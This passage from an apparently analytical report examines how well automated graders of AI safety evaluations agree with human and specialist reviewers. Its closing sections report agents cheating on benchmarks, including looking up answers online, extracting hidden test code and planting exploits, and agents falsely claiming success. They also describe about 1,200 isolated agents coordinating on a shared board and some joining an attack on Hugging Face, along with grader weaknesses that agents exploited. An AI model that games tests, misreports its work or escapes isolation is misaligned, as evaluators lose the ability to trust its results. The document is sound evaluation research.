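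Kumar and colleagues found the opposite bias and call their harmful rates "mild under-estimates", but their sampling makes it hard to know how mild. They drew 100 responses that the autograder had flagged and 100 that it had not, and 13 of the unflagged ones were harmful. Only half of that sample was unflagged, compared with about 90% of benchmark responses once their method had brought the average reported rate down to 9.9%. If 13% of the unflagged benchmark responses were also harmful, the true rate would be about 21%, more than twice the reported one. The real figure may be lower, since the sample included responses from models with their safety training removed, whose unflagged answers may be harmful more often.

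The same uncertainty affects the comparison between training methods. Kumar and colleagues argue that the autograder understates their method's benefit, because the standard method produces more harmful responses and so more misses. This follows if the autograder misses the same share of *harmful* responses from both methods. If instead 13% of each method's *unflagged* responses are harmful, the improvement shrinks from 13.6 points to about 12. We can't tell from a pooled sample of 200 which assumption is closer to the truth.

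Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but they divide both counts by all 270 cases. The usual definitions divide false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of harmful ones. The reported precision implies about 75 safe responses and 195 harmful ones, so both rates are about 13% under the usual definitions. Because the two rates are about equal, the autograder understates the share of harmful responses when it is above about half and overstates it when it is below. Their claim that the reported harmful-response rates are lower bounds is therefore reasonable for requests in the past tense, where the reported rate was 84.4%, but not for requests in the future tense, where it was 42.8%.

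It is also unclear how well the two human experts agreed with each other. The paper reports a kappa of 0.692 for them, but calculating kappa from the counts of agreement between the autograder and the human labels gives nearly the same number. The reported figure may be the autograder's kappa, mislabeled as the experts'.

One reason to keep the human-reviewed sample small is to limit reviewers' exposure to disturbing material. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) worked with violent and explicit images in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, so they relied mainly on an autograder and reviewed a subset of 300 by hand.

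### Refusals that keep talking

In all 43 false alarms in Lin and colleagues' sample, the model refused clearly, then explained why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm or what legal alternatives existed. The autograder apparently reacted to the topic. Random errors would have been spread over many kinds of response, but these would affect only models that explain their refusals, not those that refuse in one sentence.

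One failure that Said and Sani describe is "hedged assistance", in which the model refuses a harmful request and then provides the help anyway. An autograder that gives too much weight to the opening refusal will pass these responses, while one that gives too much weight to the topic will flag safe refusals as well. To tell the two apart, the autograder has to judge whether the text after the refusal would help someone do harm.

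Other experiments support this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted autograders' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who found models giving answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong, which fool autograders into reporting a successful attack. These reports are false alarms if the rubric grades usable harm, but it is less clear whether they are wrong if it grades willingness, because the model only pretended to comply.

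The error rate in Lin and colleagues' sample gives an idea of how far style alone could move a score. If long explanations lowered the batch autograder's specificity from 93.3% to the 86.3% in that sample, false alarms would rise from 120 to about 247. The reported harmful rate would rise from 15% to 21%, even though the number of harmful responses would still be 200. These false alarms could become a larger problem as developers train models to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

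### Language, definitions and the choice of autograder

The language of a request can change how a model responds and how accurately the autograder rates the response. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) translated persuasive harmful requests into four Indian languages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the responses, counting 4 or 5 as harmful. For one model trained mainly on Hindi and English, the attack success rate was 68.3% in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate may only mean the model writes the language badly, since a short or incoherent answer is less likely to meet the criteria for harm. The autograder could also be worse at recognizing harm in Punjabi, which would lower the rate further. Human labels in each language are needed to separate these explanations.

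Said and Sani used the same autograder on English and Hausa, a West African language, but validated it on the two languages combined. They found Claude Opus 4.5 safer in Hausa, with 44.6% safe responses against 37.1% in English. If the autograder's rate of missing harmful responses were roughly ten points higher in Hausa, that would be enough to produce the gap even if the model behaved the same in both languages. Such a difference in miss rates is plausible because the misses in their sample were subtle harms that the human experts caught, but the pooled figures can't confirm it.

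Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a model asked for a script to spread malware writes a few lines of Python that define functions for listing and deleting files. They count this as a violation. A reviewer who asked whether the script could spread anything would call it safe, and so might an autograder that is good enough at analyzing code to detect that it can't. But the definition of harm probably doesn't explain the false alarms in the Coin Flip study, because its reviewers counted willing but useless answers as harmful and still called 78% of the flagged responses safe.

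The choice of autograder also matters, and a newer model can agree with human labels less often than an older one. On Kumar and colleagues' 200 responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama Guard 2 agreed on 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5, by far the newest of the four, on only 82%. Kumar and colleagues do not report the direction of Sonnet 5's disagreements, so it may have missed harm or applied a different standard. Either way, an evaluator who replaced GPT-4o-mini with Sonnet 5 but still reported the old agreement figure would overstate agreement by 11 points.

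All four autograders in the Coin Flip study date from 2024, and HarmBench's classifier is built on Llama 2, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the frontier models that many evaluators use as autograders in 2026. But those frontier models may still grade inaccurately. The published results don't include their grades for the study's 6,642 responses, and Sonnet 5's score suggests that greater general ability doesn't guarantee a better match with a particular rubric.

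An autograder may also favor models from its own family. To check, Said and Sani regraded 150 responses with GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o only 18%. Said and Sani call this "kinship bias". If the 150 responses were divided equally among three models, as the percentages suggest, the gap is four responses. Without human labels for them, GPT-4o could just as easily be wrong.

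### Reusing a validation on another model

An autograder's sensitivity and specificity depend on the responses it grades. Validating it on one model's responses supports estimates of both for that model, on similar prompts in the same language, with the same rubric and autograder version. The results also give a reason to try the autograder on another model and some idea of which mistakes to look for, but they don't provide error rates for that model.

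The mistakes an autograder made on one model help an evaluator decide what to check on a new one. If it wrongly flagged the first model's explained refusals, the evaluator should read the new model's explained refusals first. The absence of a mistake is less informative, because the first model may never have written the kind of response that causes it. For example, validating an autograder on curt refusals and full compliance provides almost no evidence about how it grades three-paragraph refusals.

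Pooling several models in one sample helps if the evaluator also looks at each model separately. Lin and colleagues spread their 500 responses over five models, about 100 each. On average, the errors raised the reported harmful rate by eight points. If half of the 43 false alarms came from one model, that model's rate would be about 20 points too high and the others' only about five. This could change the ranking of the five models without changing the pooled kappa of 0.81.

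For a new model, people should label a fresh sample that includes both flagged and unflagged responses. If the evaluator draws equal numbers of each, as Kumar and colleagues did, the evaluator must reweight the results to match each group's share of the full batch. Comparing two models requires a labelled sample from each.

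## Checking autograders against specialists in biology and health

Few people can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether medical advice would hurt a particular patient, though most can tell whether a scam message is convincing. A careful layperson can therefore follow the rubric and still mislabel responses in biology and health, so the evaluator has to compare autograders with both specialists and non-specialists. An autograder can be more accurate than non-specialists but still much less accurate than specialists. Agreement with one specialist is also weak evidence of accuracy if another would have given a different verdict.

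### RAND's test of five grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of using a language model to score open-ended answers. The simplest, the single rubric, puts the whole rubric and the response in one prompt and asks for a score. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items method asks about one required element at a time and adds up the results. Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. The last method uses DSPy, software that repeatedly rewrites the prompt to reduce the error on synthetic examples.

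The researchers measured error as the average distance between the autograder's score and the human reference score, as a percentage of the scale's length. On a scale from 0 to 6, a half-point difference is an error of 8.3%.

| Dataset | Reference grades | GPT-4.1, single rubric | Baseline autograder | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTAQ, biology answers | 48 answers, three biologists each | 12.0% | None | 18.7% |
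| TwistDNA, agents doing a biology task | 70 runs, one biologist each | 3.8% | 12.9% | Not tested |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 596 responses, three people each | 9.8% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| PERSUADE, school essays | 235 essays, two or three graders each | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |

RAND's main result is that the single rubric cut the error by 9 percentage points on TwistDNA and by 21 to 25 points on HarmBench, depending on the model. Both baselines were weak. The HarmBench baseline was Prometheus, a fine-tuned autograder built on a model of the Llama 2 generation, and the TwistDNA baseline was the smallest version of GPT-4.1. The result is good evidence for using a stronger model, but it doesn't show how close that model's grading comes to a biologist's.

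On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5% with criteria decomposition and to 43.6% with metaprompting. However, asking about one item at a time seemed to help some weaker models. On BioTAQ, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

By contrast, *RubricsTree* (2026), a framework for grading health assistants, replaced overall scores with a tree of yes/no questions, and agreement with six medical experts rose from an intraclass correlation of 0.291 to 0.876. The results may conflict because RAND's rubrics already spelled out what earned each score, while the *RubricsTree* baseline applied broad principles. Splitting up a vague question forces someone to decide what it means. When a rubric has already settled that, splitting it further may only add chances for error.

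### Parity with non-specialists

For BioTAQ, Dev and colleagues also recruited three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology. GPT-4.1's error over three runs on the same answers was 5.3 points lower than theirs. After Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the autograder was as accurate as the non-specialists.

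The pilot is too small to establish that. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. The control for individual graders may also have changed the comparison. With that control, the regression estimates the non-specialists' error at 13.7%, five points below their actual average, which is what we'd expect if it had compared GPT-4.1 with only one of them. If so, the other two had an average error of about 21%, and which non-specialist did the grading mattered more than whether a non-specialist or GPT-4.1 did it.

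It is also unclear how much help the assistants had. RAND's main text says their instructions discouraged outside resources, but the appendix says they were "neither encouraged nor discouraged" from using the internet or AI tools. If any of the assistants asked a chatbot, the pilot partly compared one model with another.

A larger pilot would still not settle the question of danger, because biologists had already decided what a good answer should contain. BioTAQ's rubrics list between 1 and 22 of these items, and the research assistants marked each one as present or absent. Someone can find a named step without knowing why it matters, and neither the assistants nor GPT-4.1 had to notice a fatal mistake that the rubric didn't mention.

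The results don't show how much one biologist's grades differ from other biologists', so we can't tell whether 12% is a good error for GPT-4.1. It is a much worse grader than biologists if they typically differ by 3% or less, but may be about as good if they differ by 12%. A small older model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

The savings are less doubtful. Each research assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about $0.16, or 1,500 times less. At typical crowd-work rates, people would still cost more than 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the biologists who wrote the rubrics and made the reference grades, whom an evaluator has to pay in either case.

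### When specialists check long scientific answers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared its autograder directly with specialists. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model writes detailed instructions for a scientific project, such as genetically modifying a petunia. Experts write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means that the plan is feasible. The autograder grades each plan ten times and reports the median. Two experts then grade five plans per task, chosen at random from those the autograder rated feasible.

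In the petunia test, the experts lowered the autograder's scores for more than 70% of a small sample of plans. The rubric required plans to name a specific component, but the autograder often accepted a generic one. Taking the median of ten runs couldn't correct this leniency because it was consistent across runs.

The autograder had rated 86% of the plans by o1-preview, a 2024 model, as feasible. If 70% of those plans fell below the threshold on review, the feasible share would drop to about 26%. The actual drop may be smaller, since the sample covered several models and a lowered score can still be above 5. Because the experts "stuck closely to the content of the rubric", their disagreement with the autograder doesn't prove that the plans would have failed. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component matters, and if it doesn't, the rubric is at fault.

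The experts saw only plans that the autograder had passed, so they could not find feasible plans that it had failed. This is a serious gap in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model could reach the goal by a valid route that isn't in the rubric, and the autograder would give it a low score. A non-specialist would probably make the same mistake.

AISI reports much better agreement on short answers of 100 to 400 words, with typical alpha values of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*). For each new AI system, experts with PhDs usually grade 50 answers per question set, which is enough to catch a large problem. If the autograder agrees with the experts on 45 of the 50, the margin of error on that 90% agreement rate is about eight percentage points either way.

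### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has produced the largest public comparison between physicians and an autograder. A criterion might ask whether a response tells the user to seek emergency care, and physicians mark it as met or not met. Researchers usually report agreement as macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two labels. For each label,

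F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

and macro F1 is the average of the two values. In the batch of 2,000 responses, F1 is 0.72 for "harmful" and 0.96 for "safe", so macro F1 is 0.84.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked GPT-4.1's grading on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. Its macro F1 against physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.681 between physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared graders with physicians on 52 of the English cases, and there the autograders scored lower (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians (0.728). Whether an autograder matches physicians can therefore depend on which cases the evaluator picks.

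The result can also depend on how the evaluator builds the reference. On the Japanese cases, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the adjudicated labels. Those labels came partly from their own votes, which inflates the latter two scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by scoring each of three physicians against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagree. It then accepts the autograder if its macro F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, making it easier to pass.

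*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagreed, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. They split on 22.5% of cases. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered that rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so such individuals were not the main reason. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Where the medicine itself was ambiguous, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

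Adding the missing facts to the prompts is therefore worth trying before hiring more physicians. It probably won't remove most of the disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be measured because none of them graded the same case twice. Autograders vary too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 regrade HealthBench answers on another day, and 86.9% of pairwise results stayed the same.

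### Too strict and too lenient

An autograder can flag safe medical responses as unsafe or miss unsafe ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had three physicians label 120 responses. The majority labeled eight (6.7%) unsafe, while the autograder labeled 44% unsafe. The autograder caught all eight, but its precision was only 15%. Its sensitivity is also uncertain, because catching eight out of eight is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 63%. To measure sensitivity better, the researchers built another set with more unsafe responses. They selected responses by prompt type rather than by the autograder's grades, so that the set could include unsafe responses the autograder had missed.

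The same study shows why specialists need checking too. One physician labelled 5.8% of responses unsafe in one round and 87.8% in a later one, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items. The researchers excluded those labels. The other two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the items they could judge.

In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the autograder was also stricter than clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average. The paper still reports strong agreement because 79% of the autograder's safety scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores. That measure can hide a bias of almost a full point. The paper calls strictness desirable, which makes sense if a person will review what the autograder flags, but strictness also makes uncorrected safety scores too low.

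*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that, on 50 responses, all four autograders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Some of that gap comes from using the stricter clinician as the reference.

Clearer questions help, but autograders can still miss a whole category of answers. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models playing doctors gave in to patients who pressed for unnecessary care. Two physicians agreed almost perfectly on whether the models gave in (kappa = 0.936), and a panel of three autograders matched them equally well. But the physicians also put 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations in a third category, where the model avoided the issue, and the panel never used it. Measuring only overall agreement would have hidden this, so evaluators need to compare each label separately.

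### Empathy and mental health

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 dimensions in total. Median agreement, measured by a kappa that weights each disagreement by its size, was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

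This comparison favored Gemini. The researchers compared experts with each other in pairs, but compared Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is less noisy than any one person's rating. Scoring each expert against the median of the others would have been fairer and would probably have raised the experts' figure.

Agreement also varied widely by dimension. Between the experts and Gemini, it ranged from 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more to 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed that person's emotions. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites this range as a reason not to replace experts because of one agreement figure. Dismissing emotions probably matters more in a safety evaluation of companion chatbots, and the median of 0.60 doesn't reflect how little Gemini agreed with the experts on it.

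In nearly half of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. But the people seeking support had also rated their own experience on nine dimensions, and on six of them the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support were both simply generous. Even so, experts are the right reference for whether a response follows good practice, but not necessarily for whether it comforted someone.

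Psychiatrists agreed much less about the safety of mental-health responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses on eight scales after a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on ADHD, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

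The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the model made its limits clear. One gave 92% of responses a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. It may be one, but an evaluator can still decide whether the reminder is required and write that into the rubric. The psychiatrists could then apply the rule consistently without agreeing that it is the best one.

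The low intraclass correlations on harm are harder to interpret. The paper describes every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but treats one psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the harm scales as signs of more perceived harm. If 5 meant safest, that psychiatrist saw almost no harm, and the correlations could be low partly because the responses were all similarly safe.

The number of psychiatrists needed for a stable average follows from a formula. For *k* reviewers,

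reliability of the average = *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

With all eight scales pooled, the correlation was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. Reaching 0.75 would take about eight psychiatrists per response. Even then, the average might be a compromise that none of them would endorse.

### When to add a specialist and when to fix the autograder

Disagreement among specialists limits how often any autograder can agree with them, but an autograder can still agree with each specialist more often than the specialists agree with each other. In HealthBench, two physicians agree on about 77.5% of cases. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and each physician gets 13% of cases wrong at random. Two physicians would then disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench, while a perfect autograder would agree with each of them on 87%.

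Now suppose that physicians all agree on 55% of cases and are evenly divided on the other 45%. Two of them would again disagree on 22.5% of cases. But an autograder could match a randomly chosen physician on at most half of the divided cases on average, so its highest expected agreement rate would be 55% + 22.5% = 77.5%.

An autograder that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could thus be at its ceiling or almost ten points below it. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physician disagreement, rather than a weakness in the model, probably explains GPT-4.1's score of 0.709. They may be right, but the data are insufficient to tell, since 94% of the cases have labels from only two physicians. Labels from five physicians per case would help, because the five would split 3–2 on about 13% of cases if their errors were random, but on about 28% if physicians in general were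 evenly divided on 45% of cases.

If specialists' errors are random, adding a second specialist can be more useful than improving the autograder. With one physician as the reference, a perfect autograder would show 87% agreement, and one that was wrong on 5% of cases would show 83%. A sample of 50 responses would be too small to distinguish the two. The evaluator could instead have two physicians label every response and a third resolve disagreements. As long as the physicians don't tend to make the same mistakes, this would cut wrong reference labels from 13% to under 5% and require about 2.2 gradings per response.

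A second specialist adds little if specialists already agree and the autograder differs from them. In the study where the autograder called 44% of responses unsafe, two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the items they could judge in another set, so the autograder clearly needed fixing. In the empathy ratings, kappa between pairs of experts on dismissing emotions was 0.35 to 0.51, well above Gemini's 0.17, so Gemini had room to improve. On fluency, however, Gemini's 0.27 fell within the experts' own range of 0.11 to 0.41. An evaluator could hardly use those labels to show that another autograder was better, so it would be more useful to rewrite the question or add experts.

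## Reviewing long records of AI agents at work

A reviewer can read a single answer in a few minutes, but an agent may take thousands of steps, of which only one matters. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a test in which agents based on nine models produced 6,390 transcripts of attempts at 71 hacking challenges. Many were as long as a novel, which takes about six hours to read. If the 2,000 responses in the batch were that long, reading the 300 flagged ones would take about 1,800 hours instead of 15.

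An agent can break the rules and still reach a final state that looks right. In a hacking challenge, an agent proves its success by submitting a "flag", a piece of text hidden in the target system. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own transcripts and found three GPT-5 runs and one o3 run that had solved a challenge by looking up the answer online. A grader that checks only the flag would pass all four. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it used a loophole in the booking policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

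An agent can also do harm while reaching a correct result, for example by buying several products the user never asked for. A run usually counts as harmful if any step is, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, as it does with repeated attack attempts. If an autograder wrongly flags one safe step in 1,000, a harmless run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

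### From search to rescoring

Nobody can read everything, so software has to find the passages that people should read. But *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts before building any search. It suggests a mix of short and long runs, passes and failures, runs that barely passed, and runs that hit an error or a length limit. Runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps are also worth reading, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

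In one worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read low-scoring runs and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous", so the low scores were partly due to refusals rather than lack of skill. They then searched the runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this found only a few cases and missed refusals worded differently, so they needed a language model to do the search.

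CAISI built a search that uses three models to look for cheating in each transcript. Their rubric gives examples of what to include and exclude, and it has a category for cheating that doesn't fit the others. Each model reports the type of cheating, its confidence from 1 to 10, its reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI also gives the models the intended solution. This made the search more reliable, presumably because a shortcut is easier to recognize when compared with that solution.

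CAISI's published results include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If one model flags cheating with a confidence of 9 and the other two flag nothing, the average could be as low as 3, and the case would be excluded. A lower threshold makes more sense when people will check the results, because reviewers can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but never see a case below the threshold.

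A person then reads each passage in context. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at about five turns before and after the moment of interest. The reviewer also needs the original task, because one task may permit a command that another forbids. If each of the 300 flagged runs had two passages, and each passage took ten minutes to read, the reading would take 100 hours, compared with 1,800 for the full transcripts.

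Next, the reviewer classifies what happened, starting with whether the test was at fault. In AISI's study, one agent refused the task in 10% of attempts and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%, but neither figure measures hacking ability. According to Anthropic's guide, when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken.

The evaluator then has to return to the runs that the search did not flag, and can review a random sample of them to estimate how much the search missed. CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and calls these rates lower bounds. When reviewers find a new kind of misconduct in the sample, they need to add it to the rubric and search every run again, including the ones they have already cleared.

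Finally, the evaluator rescores the runs. Suppose an agent refuses 10% of attempts and solves 45% of all attempts, which is 50% of those it tries. The 45% describes what a user would get from this agent. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities probably wants the 50%, because it is a better estimate of what someone could do after removing the refusals.

Two widely available tools support this work. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with AISI, searches thousands of transcripts by keyword or with a model, and splits those too long for a model to read at once. It can also compare its results with human labels separately for each type of finding, so an evaluator can see if it detects refusals well but deception poorly. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, helps an evaluator turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric. It then applies the rubric to each run, groups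 the results by cause and records human verdicts, but as with Scout, people still have to make the labels.

In some evaluations a model also plays the user. Anthropic's auditing agents, for example, hold long adversarial conversations with the model under test. Petri and Bloom, two auditing tools released by Anthropic, also use a model to grade the transcripts. A person who checks those grades should read the simulated user's messages as well. If the user never made a clearly harmful request, a good grade is weak evidence that the model would refuse one.

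### People and autograders on the same runs

The most detailed direct comparison, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,302 runs by web agents from early 2025. The agents were built on four models and tested on five benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping and posting on a forum. Six experts read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning. For each run they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had risked unintended side effects and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. A second expert labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them.

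None of the 12 autograders had a precision above 70% on success, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed were failures. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and found 83.1% of the real successes. Its precision isn't directly comparable to the 89% agreement between experts, because precision covers only the runs the autograder passed. If 30% of runs were successful, this autograder would agree with the experts on about 84% of all runs, which is much closer to the agreement between experts.

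But the errors were more common for some models than for others. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the published percentages imply 78 runs each for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen2.5-VL, while the GPT-4o autograder counted 39 and 41. It overstated GPT-4o's successes by six and Qwen2.5-VL's by 15, which reversed their order. The benchmark's fixed rules also reversed the order, counting 20 and 23. Across the benchmarks, such rules found only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

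Side effects are closer to what a safety evaluation looks for, but the autograder was nearly useless at finding them. Lù and colleagues tested four versions of a GPT-4o mini autograder, which differed in whether they saw screenshots and a text description of the page. All four had a precision of about 7% on side effects. The figures for how many cases each version found are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, having side effects. If that is right, picking runs at random would have been about as precise. The version that found the most cases would have flagged around 760 runs to catch 55 with side effects, so a reviewer would still have had to read most of the test set.

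Reading the errors showed that autograders often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the autograder repeated the claim. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the autograder counted this as a purchase. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's commentary can make the same mistake. Checking the final state of the website, as Anthropic recommends, would catch both errors.

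These autograders are more than a year old. The 2026 models that evaluators now use are much better at most tasks and may well have higher precision on web tasks too. But when METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that a 2026 model also accepted claims too readily.

### Three scores from the same cheating

Even when reviewers agree on what an agent did, the score can depend on how they count it. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its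 intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR calculated the time horizon using three ways of counting runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. The last column of the table gives its success rate under each way of counting.

| A cheating run counts as | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the invented example |
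|---|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
| A success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | 70% |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval for the standard method spans a factor of eight, so the counting rule affects the result more than the statistical uncertainty METR would normally report. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

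Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as asked. This rule can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. That makes it the less cautious choice for a test of dangerous capabilities. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may not know how to solve. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts at the same tasks, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

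METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore judged that the model was below the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

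Evaluators define cheating differently. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. CAISI's definition includes behavior that breaks no explicit rule, such as looking up a published solution, which a reviewer who looks only for broken rules would pass. METR also warns that how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore use the same definition and instructions for both, and publish the score under each way of counting, as METR did.

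### Sampling when nobody can read everything

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened.

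The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all would take one person about 65,000 hours. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected parts themselves.

The investigators needed to know whether they had the right transcripts before they could trust any count. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in their transcripts. A more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts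 covered roughly 30% of the activity.

So the first set left out most of the attack. A count of attackers based on it would have been much too low. The share of agents that attacked would probably have been too high, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of intrusion. Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully would not have fixed either problem.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for the board's address, including some from the first set. The investigators repeated the test with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, it estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the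 activity.

This is a good way to test a search, because the random messages came from a record that did not depend on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. It works only for agents that posted on that board. METR looked for other channels and found some, but believes they carried a small minority of the communication.

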